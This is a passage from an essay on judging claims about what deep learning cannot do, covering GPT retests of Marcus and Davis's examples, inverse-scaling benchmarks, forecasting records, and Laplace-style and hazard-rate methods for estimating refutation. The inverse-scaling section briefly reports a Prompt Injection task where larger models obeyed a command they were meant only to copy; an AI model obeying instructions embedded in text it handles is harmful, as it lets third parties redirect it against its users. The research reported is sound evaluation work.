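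Even so, Alexander did not think the retests proved Marcus wrong. He compared GPT with ELIZA, an early chatbot that would restart the conversation if the user typed "Hello" an hour in. A programmer could easily fix that, but a critic could still fairly say that the new version was nothing like human intelligence. Alexander concluded only that Marcus's examples had not captured whatever GPT lacked, because later versions kept getting them right.

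### What Marcus and Davis replied

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the newer model got wrong. Davis had compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions from the magazine article. He found that the newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some errors, but did worse on some questions and improved much less than Alexander's six questions had suggested.

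The bias can be large, because models like GPT-3 choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly, and never improves. On the first run it gets about 60 wrong. If someone then retests only those 60, it gets about 36 of them right, which looks like rapid progress. It would also fail about 36 of the 90 questions it first got right, but this goes unnoticed because those questions aren't retested.

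Davis's objection is a good reason to discount the score of 4.5 out of six, but it can't explain GPT-4's fifteen out of fifteen. A model that still had a 60% chance of getting each item right would get all fifteen only about once in 2,100 attempts.

Another possible explanation is that the questions had entered the training data. Marcus raised this in 2022, pointing out that companies keep their training data secret, and by 2023 some of the prompts had been online for three years. There is some evidence against it. Alexander had tried a similar question alongside each original and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. The articles that published the failures also contained mostly wrong answers, so copying them would not have helped. A company could still have trained its model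 on corrected versions of its critics' questions. The fifteen correct answers are therefore good evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about similar ones.

Marcus's main reply was that the particular questions had never been the point. OpenAI had not given him and Davis proper access to GPT-3, so they had tried only about 150 prompts through someone else's account, and he did not expect every example to be solid. He cared about six kinds of failure:

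- biological reasoning
- physical reasoning
- social reasoning
- practical reasoning
- keeping track of objects and people
- non sequiturs

He accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given question had gone up, but he saw "zero qualitative change" and thought that the models still lacked any model of the world. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase then popular for improving answers. GPT-3's answer was nine months, based on a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born.

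Later models are harder to score on these kinds of failure because there is no fixed list of questions for each kind. Some later models still made such errors. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. In one, the model is told that it has a board game and a video game, that there is a 13% probability that they are imported, and that a friend doubts there are more than 38 games in total. Asked how many games there were, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it replied at once, but 26, which is 13 × 2, after reasoning at length.

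Across all questions of this type, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when a question contained five distractions. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. Distractions drawn from unrelated subjects, such as philosophy, made almost no difference.

Marcus would recognise the 26 games as a non sequitur, five years after he and Davis wrote about GPT-3. His prediction that such errors would persist therefore did much better than his examples, but it was also a much weaker claim. People make errors of all six kinds too, so finding some does not distinguish a model that understands the world from one that doesn't. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures with a day's unrestricted access to GPT-4, but he did not say how many, or out of how many attempts. To count a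 claim about a kind of failure as right or wrong, we need an error rate on new questions.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Marcus and Davis collected whatever the latest model got wrong. A more demanding approach is to look for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Scaling up seems least likely to fix these failures. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe a public contest to find examples. Entrants had to supply at least 300 test questions and show that larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so entrants could not just exploit the quirks of GPT-3. People hired to check the questions agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

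The contest drew 99 entries, and eleven won a third prize of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, partly because few entrants had shown that failure on their task would matter in practice.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Larger PaLM models still did worse on four tasks and did better throughout on one. On the other six, performance fell and then rose again as model size increased, which Wei and colleagues called U-shaped scaling. The table also includes what McKenzie and colleagues reported about GPT-4.

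| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without correcting an error in it | Fell, then partly recovered | No result |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Fell, then partly recovered | Worse than chance |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Fell | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a sentence without obeying the command in it | Fell | No result |
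| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Fell, then partly recovered | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Fell | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Fell, then partly recovered | No result |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Fell, then recovered | No result |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Fell | Good |
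| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then recovered | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the U shape arises because many of the tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. On this account, if the question is what a beagle is not a type of and the options are "dog" and "pigeon", a small model answers at random. A medium-sized model links beagles with dogs but does not process the "not", so it answers "dog" with high confidence. A large enough model also processes the "not" and answers "pigeon".

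The number of reversals depends on the rule for counting them. Anyone who predicted from the contest results that performance would keep falling would have been wrong about seven of the eleven tasks. But on four of those seven, which "partly recovered", the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest, so at most three tasks qualify if a reversal requires the largest model to beat the smallest. Wei and colleagues warned that U-shaped scaling did not mean anyone had solved the tasks. When they added one worked example to the prompt, none of the four tasks where performance had kept falling still showed a steady decline.

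GPT-4 did well on four of the six tasks for which McKenzie and colleagues had results, including Into the Unknown, on which PaLM had only got worse with size. But on Prompt Injection, models first improved with size and then got worse, apparently because the larger ones were better at following instructions and so obeyed the command they were supposed to copy.

Later models have done much better on most of the tasks. In 2025 Gema and colleagues ran nine of the eleven, leaving out Prompt Injection and Sig Figs, on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment varied how long each model reasoned, not model size, so it can't show whether the original trends have reversed, though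 high scores leave little room for a decline.

Meanwhile, researchers keep finding new examples of inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5% on average. Some of this gap is probably luck, because anyone who searches that many problems for reversals will find a few by chance. (Alexander's retest had a similar flaw.)

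Results that recur in several families of models are more convincing. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers four families of models that take both images and text. It lists 13 combinations of skill and dataset on which some larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of the families. One of the skills is solving jigsaws. Another, reasoning about several views of a scene, showed the pattern in all four. The record for inverse scaling resembles the one for Marcus's errors. Most of the original examples faded as models improved, but a claim that there will always be some task on which larger models do worse has survived so far.

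### What forecasters expected

Forecasting tournaments have an advantage over lists of errors, because participants write down probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

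| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The participants were making forecasts and didn't have to say that AI was incapable of anything, but a dated forecast implies a probability that AI will not do something by that date. A superforecaster who gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance was 97.7% sure that no AI system would manage it by then. The squared error of that forecast is 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the experts' figure and 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Models also scored higher than the participants expected on all three benchmarks. The four surprises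 shouldn't count as four separate mistakes, because the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

The participants expected clean energy to advance faster than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines that year, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen plants need construction, finance and customers, while an AI developer can raise a test score by releasing a new model. This difference is a reason to judge claims about deployment separately from claims about test performance.

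Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and early results suggest that their AI forecasts are still too low. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published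 a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some he had made as a panel member. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

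The biggest miss Todd reports concerned original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

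Todd had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that progress was fast. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

People who already expected rapid progress made smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4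 billion. Forecasters often underestimate AI, but not consistently enough to justify raising every forecast by the same amount.

### Forecasts that promised too much

Confident public predictions about AI have mostly erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor evaluated twelve forecasts about that year and found nine too optimistic. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Of the other three forecasts, Marcus's was fully correct, one was partly right, and Taylor's own was too pessimistic.

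Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades the "loudest" predictions, reports a similar record of four misses out of five. Those misses also include the Musk and Amodei forecasts, so the site adds little independent evidence.

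AI researchers have made over-optimistic predictions since the field began. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the early ones to their sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive growth in science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% wrongly expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% wrongly expected them within 50.

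But 42% had said that it would take more than 50 years, and Muehlhauser concluded that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. In one of the most famous quotations, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

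These failed forecasts support claims that AI will not do something by a given date, but they are very weak evidence that it never will. Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 failed, but a computer did beat the champion in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. The delay can be much shorter. Taylor marked as false a 2024 forecast that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its AI solution to one about nine months after that deadline. Todd's rule of thumb for recent statements by AI company leaders is that whatever they promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen.

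The two records are compatible because they cover different people and different outcomes. The organisers of the tournament and the panel chose both the forecasters and the outcomes, many of which were test scores. The people on Taylor's list volunteered their predictions, some had products to sell, and several predicted that AI would outdo people in general or take over their jobs. A new claim that no model will reach some test score by 2028 is more like the tournament's questions, on which sceptical forecasts did badly. A claim that AI will not replace half of all office workers by 2028 is about the kind of outcome on Taylor's list, where the predictions did badly because they expected too much of AI.

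Refuted limit claims are also easier to remember and count than claims that held. A refutation happens on a particular day, often with a demonstration that makes the news, as the Olympiad result did, while no event marks a claim that holds. Someone can at least check a dated claim at its deadline. Marcus correctly forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a list of tasks by the end of 2025, but this entered the record only because Taylor collects old predictions every year. Only a refutation can settle a claim that deep learning will never do something, so a list of settled claims of this kind would show a 100% failure rate, no matter how many of the unsettled ones were true.

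## How does a record become a probability?

The simplest way to turn a record into a probability is to use the raw rate. If four of six earlier claims fell, the next one has a 67% chance of falling. Raw rates work badly for short records. If none of three earlier claims fell, the raw rate is zero, but nobody should be certain that the fourth will stand. The usual first correction is Laplace's rule, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

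(s + 1)/(n + 2)

For a limit claim, a trial is an occasion on which someone could have refuted it, and a success is a refutation.

### Where the rule comes from

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the formula by counting, using a problem about billiard balls that Thomas Bayes posed in the 18th century. With six trials and four successes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone rolls a ball along a table, and it is equally likely to stop anywhere between the two ends. This ball is the marker.
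2. Every later ball has some chance f of stopping to the left of the marker. We can't see where the marker is, so every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is what "a uniform prior" means.
3. Six more balls roll. We learn only that four stopped to the left and two to the right, so the order on the table is LLLL|RR, where | is the marker.
4. One more ball is about to roll. The seven balls on the table leave eight gaps, counting the two ends. All orders of eight balls are equally likely, so the new ball has a 1/8 chance of landing in each gap.
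5. Five of the eight gaps are to the left of the marker, so the chance of another ball on the left is 5/8.

In general, s balls on the left make s + 1 gaps there, out of n + 2 in all.

Calculus gives the same answer. The probability of four successes and two failures is proportional to f⁴(1 − f)², and the average value of f under that curve is

∫f⁵(1 − f)² df / ∫f⁴(1 − f)² df = (1/168)/(1/105) = 5/8

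The derivation assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, whatever happened in the others, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before the first trial.

### One record counted in two ways

When Alexander retested six of GPT-3's errors on a newer version, it got four clearly right. If each error is a trial, the chance that the newer version would correct another such error is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 5/8, or 62.5%. Marcus, judging the same progress in 2022, thought models had overcome none of his six kinds of failure. If each kind is a trial, the chance for another kind is (0 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 1/8, or 12.5%.

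The formula, the number of trials and the period are the same, so the whole gap of 50 points comes from whether the forecaster counts individual errors or kinds of failure. A model can correct an error with one good answer, but it overcomes a kind of failure only when it stops making errors of that kind. Laplace's rule gives no reason to prefer either unit, so the forecaster has to look at what would refute the new claim. Individual errors are the better record if one right answer would refute it, and kinds of failure are better if that would take reliable social reasoning.

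Neither set of six counts as six independent trials, because one model produced all the answers and one person judged each set. If Marcus's six verdicts amount to one verdict on one model, the record is zero successes in one trial, and the rule gives 1/3 instead of 1/8. A record also goes out of date. GPT-4 answered fifteen out of fifteen questions correctly, which would give a probability of 16/17, or 94%, that it answers another question of the same sort correctly.

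The uniform prior is a choice too. Arbital gives an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 and 1 and leads to (s + ½)/(n + 1). Four successes out of six then gives 64%, close to Laplace's 62.5%. But no successes out of six gives 7%, little more than half of Laplace's 12.5%. The prior matters most when the record contains no successes, as it does for any claim that still stands.

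### Fifty per cent before any evidence

Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no trials. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how serious a problem this is. He was estimating when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He dated the start of the effort to 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and treated each year as a trial. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. But people already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

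Later evidence reduces the error but doesn't remove it. After 64 years of failure, the rule still gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson argues that this was too high because the starting figure was too high.

His repair replaces the 50% with a figure the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability. A further input, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures reduce it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the idea by pointing out that Laplace's formula works as if someone had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson keeps the virtual success and adds more virtual failures. A first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, amounts to one virtual success and 299 virtual failures. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

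1/(γ + n/α)

where γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability and α is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the special case γ = 2 and α = 1.

Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because its inputs come from common sense and broadly similar cases. For AGI he chose a first-trial probability of about 1/300 a year, with a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He got about 1/170 from well-known mathematical conjectures, based on the rough yearly chance that someone would resolve an open one. He got 1/300 to 1/50 from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and less than 1/130 from the rarity of technologies that transformed work and society. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 20% to about 4%.

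For virtual successes, Davidson asked which values would lead to a sensible change of mind. Suppose that the first-trial probability is 1/100 and that a hundred years of failure follow:

| Virtual successes | Chance on the next trial after 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/110 |

He thought a value of 0.1 made the estimate fall much too far. A value of 10 made it fall too little, since a hundred failures in a row would be somewhat surprising (a chance of about 37%) if the true figure were 1/100. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

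Limit claims need a much higher first-trial probability than AGI did, because some are refuted within months. If 30% of comparable claims were refuted in their first year, γ is 3.33. A claim that has stood for three years then has a 1/(3.33 + 3) = 16% chance of being refuted in its fourth year with one virtual success, or 1/(3.33 + 6) = 11% with half of one. Laplace's rule, which starts at 50%, gives 20%. That starting value is a smaller error for limit claims than for AGI, but it still makes refutation seem more likely than the record of comparable claims suggests.

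### Years or months

Unlike a list of six questions, a stretch of time has to be divided into trials before Laplace's rule can be applied. If Davidson had used two-year trials, the rule would have given an 83% probability of AGI in the first ten years, and with monthly trials it would have given 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use the example of two seismologists to illustrate the problem. Their imaginary region has had no earthquake for a decade. The first seismologist treats the decade as a single failed trial and gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The second treats it as ten failed trials, one for each year, multiplies 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started with different priors. Before any data, the first method gives a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and the second gives it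 a 1/11 chance.

Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to let events arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which has the same shape whether λ is a rate per month or per year. That prior gives no usable answer when nothing has happened yet, so they add one virtual success. If S events have occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

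If the observer started the clock at the first event, the exponent is −S, because that event was bound to be in the record and carries no information. For a claim that has stood for T years, S is zero and the formula becomes T/(T + t). A claim that has stood for three years therefore has a 3/5 chance of standing for two more. Counting in months gives the same probability, 36/60.

### Why a fresh claim has to borrow a rate

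The time-invariant formula works badly for new claims. For a claim published yesterday, T is one day, so the formula gives it a 1/366 chance, or about 0.3%, of lasting another year. At the moment of publication, the formula gives a chance of zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does worst when the period of observation is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. They recommend priors like Davidson's in such cases.

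Nobody has had time to refute a new claim, so its survival is not yet evidence of its strength. Its rate has to come from earlier claims in its class, and its own record starts to count only as it ages. In the denominator of Davidson's formula, the class contributes γ and the claim's own record contributes n/α. With a first-year rate of 30% and one virtual success, the two terms are equal after about three years and four months.

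Some claims look newer than they are. If a critic in 2026 repeats a claim that others made in 2022, and developers have been working on the problem ever since, we should count the time without success from 2022. Davidson calls this date the regime start-time. Failure before it is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards.

### Claims that are still unresolved

Counting past claims is awkward because many of them are unresolved, neither refuted nor past a deadline. Take an invented class of twelve:

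| State today | Years each claim has stood or stood before falling | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 10 |
| Unresolved | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 4 | 10 |

Five of the twelve claims fell within three years, so counting the unresolved claims as having held gives a new claim of this kind a 42% chance of falling in that time. That is probably too low, because five of the six unresolved claims are less than three years old and some of them will probably fall before they reach that age. Leaving out the unresolved claims gives five out of six, or 83%, which is too high because it excludes claims for having lasted.

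A hazard rate avoids both mistakes. It is the chance per unit of time that a claim still standing falls, and the estimate is

λ = refutations / claim-years

where claim-years are the years that all the claims together have spent exposed to refutation. Here that is 6/20 = 0.3 a year. The chance that a claim survives for t years is e^(−λt), so the chance that it falls within three years is 1 − e^(−0.9) = 59%. A rate of 0.3 a year means a 26% chance of falling in any one year, slightly less than 30%, because a claim can fall only once.

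The formula comes from choosing the λ that makes the whole record most probable. A claim that fell after t years contributes λe^(−λt), and one that still stands after t years contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying the twelve terms gives λ⁶e^(−20λ), which is largest when λ is 6/20. A dated claim that still stands at its deadline contributes the years up to that deadline and none after it.

Sevilla and Erdil treat unfinished waits the same way in an example about large earthquakes in Chile, which struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. The gaps between them were about four years and one year, and another seven years had passed without one by the time of writing. Those seven years enter the calculation as e^(−7λ), where λ is the yearly rate of large earthquakes. The calculation gives a 38% chance of no such earthquake in the next seven and a half years, compared with 16% if the seven quiet years are left out.

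A hazard rate is less reliable when the list of claims behind it is short or incomplete. With only six refutations, the rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the chance of refutation within three years could easily be from 42% to 72%. The uncertainty is greater if one new model refuted several of the six claims. The list may also leave out claims that still stand. If it is missing six, each two years old, the rate is actually 6/32 = 0.19, and the three-year chance drops from 59% to 43%.

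### Leaving room for "never"

All the formulas so far imply that someone will eventually refute every limit claim. At a constant hazard rate above zero, a claim's chance of surviving t years shrinks towards zero as t grows. Laplace's rule has the same consequence, which philosophers and statisticians have long complained about.

Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the modern debate to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1918 Broad considered a population of n things, of which someone has examined m and found that all of them have some property. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability that all n have the property is

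(m + 1)/(n + 1)

A general law therefore cannot become probable until someone has examined nearly everything it covers. The statistician Harold Jeffreys later pointed out that on this basis nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples, and called the result "preposterous".

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes a similar calculation that Augustus De Morgan had made in 1847. If all of the first 100 cases fit a law and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest fitting. For a limit claim, the cases are models. If all 100 models tested so far have failed and 1,000 more are to come, Laplace's rule gives a 9% chance that all 1,000 will fail too. If the supply of future models is endless, the chance is zero. Anyone who uses the rule therefore gives zero probability to the claim that no model will ever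 pass before looking at any evidence, and no number of failures can raise that probability.

De Morgan thought people were right to trust general laws more than this, because they also have other reasons to expect nature to be regular. Laplace put the odds of another sunrise at about 1.8 million to one, but Arbital similarly argues that he should have treated "the sun always rises" as especially likely from the start.

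The repair is to give the law a probability of its own. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed this in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923, and in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a formula. If k is the prior probability that there are no exceptions at all, and every other rate of exceptions is equally likely, then after n cases without an exception the probability of the law is

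(n + 1)k/(nk + 1)

If the probability k that a pattern has no exceptions starts at 50%, ten cases that fit the pattern raise it to 92%. In a comparison by Wagenmakers and colleagues, Laplace's rule then gives only a 50% chance that the next eleven cases will also fit, while Haldane's approach gives 96%.

For claims that stand or fall over time, the same idea works with a hazard rate. Let q be the prior probability that nobody will ever refute the claim, and let λ be the hazard rate if it is false. A true claim is certain to survive T years, and a false one survives with probability e^(−λT). By Bayes' rule, the probability of "never" after T years is

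q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−λT))

Take 20% for q and 0.3 a year for λ. After three years without a refutation, e^(−0.9) is 0.407, so the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.407) = 38%. It reaches 50% after about four years and seven months, and 83% after ten years. Other inputs give the following figures after three years:

| Hazard rate if the claim is false | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
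| 0.1 a year | 7% | 25% | 57% |
| 0.3 a year | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| 0.6 a year | 24% | 60% | 86% |

Both inputs matter a great deal. The higher the hazard rate, the more a claim's survival counts in its favour. Optimists about deep learning, who expect false limit claims to be refuted quickly, should therefore be more impressed than sceptics when one survives, though this may seem backwards. If false claims tend to last for decades, three years of survival is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

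The chance of a refutation in the coming year is less sensitive to the hazard rate. With q at 20%, a new claim has a 21% chance of being refuted in its first year at a hazard rate of 0.3, and a 36% chance at 0.6. If it survives three years, its chance of being refuted in the fourth is 16% at the lower rate and 18% at the higher. A higher hazard rate makes a false claim more likely to be refuted, but it also makes a surviving claim more likely to be true, and by the fourth year the two effects nearly cancel.

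Davidson found the same pattern for AGI when he started with a 20% probability that it was impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure raised that 20% only to 23%. With 1/10, they raised it to 67%, because a forecaster that optimistic would have expected AGI much sooner. He took this as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20. In his final central estimate he put 10% on "impossible", a weight he says he set by intuition.

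Users of the formula can easily count true claims twice. The rate of 0.3 in the invented class came from all twelve claims, but some of them may be true and so can't be refuted. The formula needs the rate among false claims only, which is higher if any of the twelve are true. If each had a 20% chance of being true, the rate that best fits the record is about 0.37, and the probability of "never" after three years rises from 38% to 43%.

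The record alone can't determine q. A claim that has survived so far may be true, or it may be false and not yet refuted. A short record can hardly distinguish a class with many true claims from one whose false claims take a long time to refute. A forecaster therefore has to estimate q mainly from arguments about why the systems fail.

### When a year contains more progress than it used to

A yearly rate assumes that each year offers about as many chances of refutation as any other. This can badly distort the result when the start date is very early, as Davidson found when estimating the chance of AGI by 2036. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that humans have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, the thousands of years of failure lower the chance to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought very little technical progress. When Davidson weighted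 each year by an estimate of that progress, the chance was 3.1%, not far below the 4.2% he got by starting in 1956.

He therefore tried two other units for a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, and the other was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. If these quantities grow quickly, one year contains many trials.

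| Unit of trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson chose a first-trial probability for researcher-years by asking what growth in research he had implicitly assumed when he counted calendar years. He used 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development since 1930. If AI research had grown at that rate, counting researcher-years would have given the same probability as counting calendar years. He estimated from the number of published papers that it had grown at 11%, which about doubled the probability. His figures for computing power depended on guesses that the largest training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. These forecasts date from 2021, and a new one would need current growth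 rates.

The same adjustment works for limit claims. Suppose that the twelve invented claims date from a time when the computing power behind the largest models doubled once a year. The hazard rate is then 0.3 per doubling. If computing power later doubles twice a year, the yearly rate becomes 0.6, and the chance that a new claim is refuted within a year rises from 26% to 45%. If it doubles only once every two years, the chance is 14%. A forecaster who kept using the old yearly rate would overestimate how long limit claims last when computing power grows faster and underestimate it when growth slows.

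The best unit depends on what would have to change for the claim to become false. Computing power suits failures that tend to disappear in larger models. If the claim is that the field lacks some method, researchers' effort is more relevant, since someone has to invent it. Calendar years may be best for claims about deployment, because a bigger training run does not by itself speed up deployment. Davidson weighted his three units equally, which is reasonable if you can't tell which one matters.

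### Is a constant chance the wrong model?

Critics can fairly object that any model with a constant chance of success per trial misrepresents research. Each advance builds on earlier ones, so the chance of success is close to zero at first and rises as researchers fill in the missing pieces.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and offers three replies. First, the forecaster can start counting trials later, once success has become possible. Second, the model can require several separate achievements. He tried this with a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research the same. Requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The change was small because the model contains no information about how many achievements are still missing,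 and after several decades there might be only one. Third, he argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that any other reasonable way of spreading the probability over the trials would change the results by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

These replies are more convincing for AGI than for most limit claims. Davidson's models differ most in the first few years and came within a factor of two of each other only after 20 to 50 years of research. Many limit claims are proved wrong long before that. A claim about an ability that needs three separate advances may be very unlikely to be proved wrong for two years and then quite likely to be, and a constant rate would be wrong for both periods.

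People who study limit claims can check the assumption of a constant hazard rate because they have many claims to compare, whereas there is only one AGI. They can calculate the rate separately for claims of different ages. In the invented class, there were three refutations in the 10.5 claim-years that fell within a claim's first year, and three in the 9.5 claim-years after that. The rates are 0.29 and 0.32 per claim-year, so a constant rate fits well, although six refutations would reveal only a very large difference. The rate can fall with age even if no claim gets stronger, because when a class mixes claims that are easy to refute with harder ones, the easy ones are refuted first. Davidson's formula allows for this, since its estimate falls with every failed trial.

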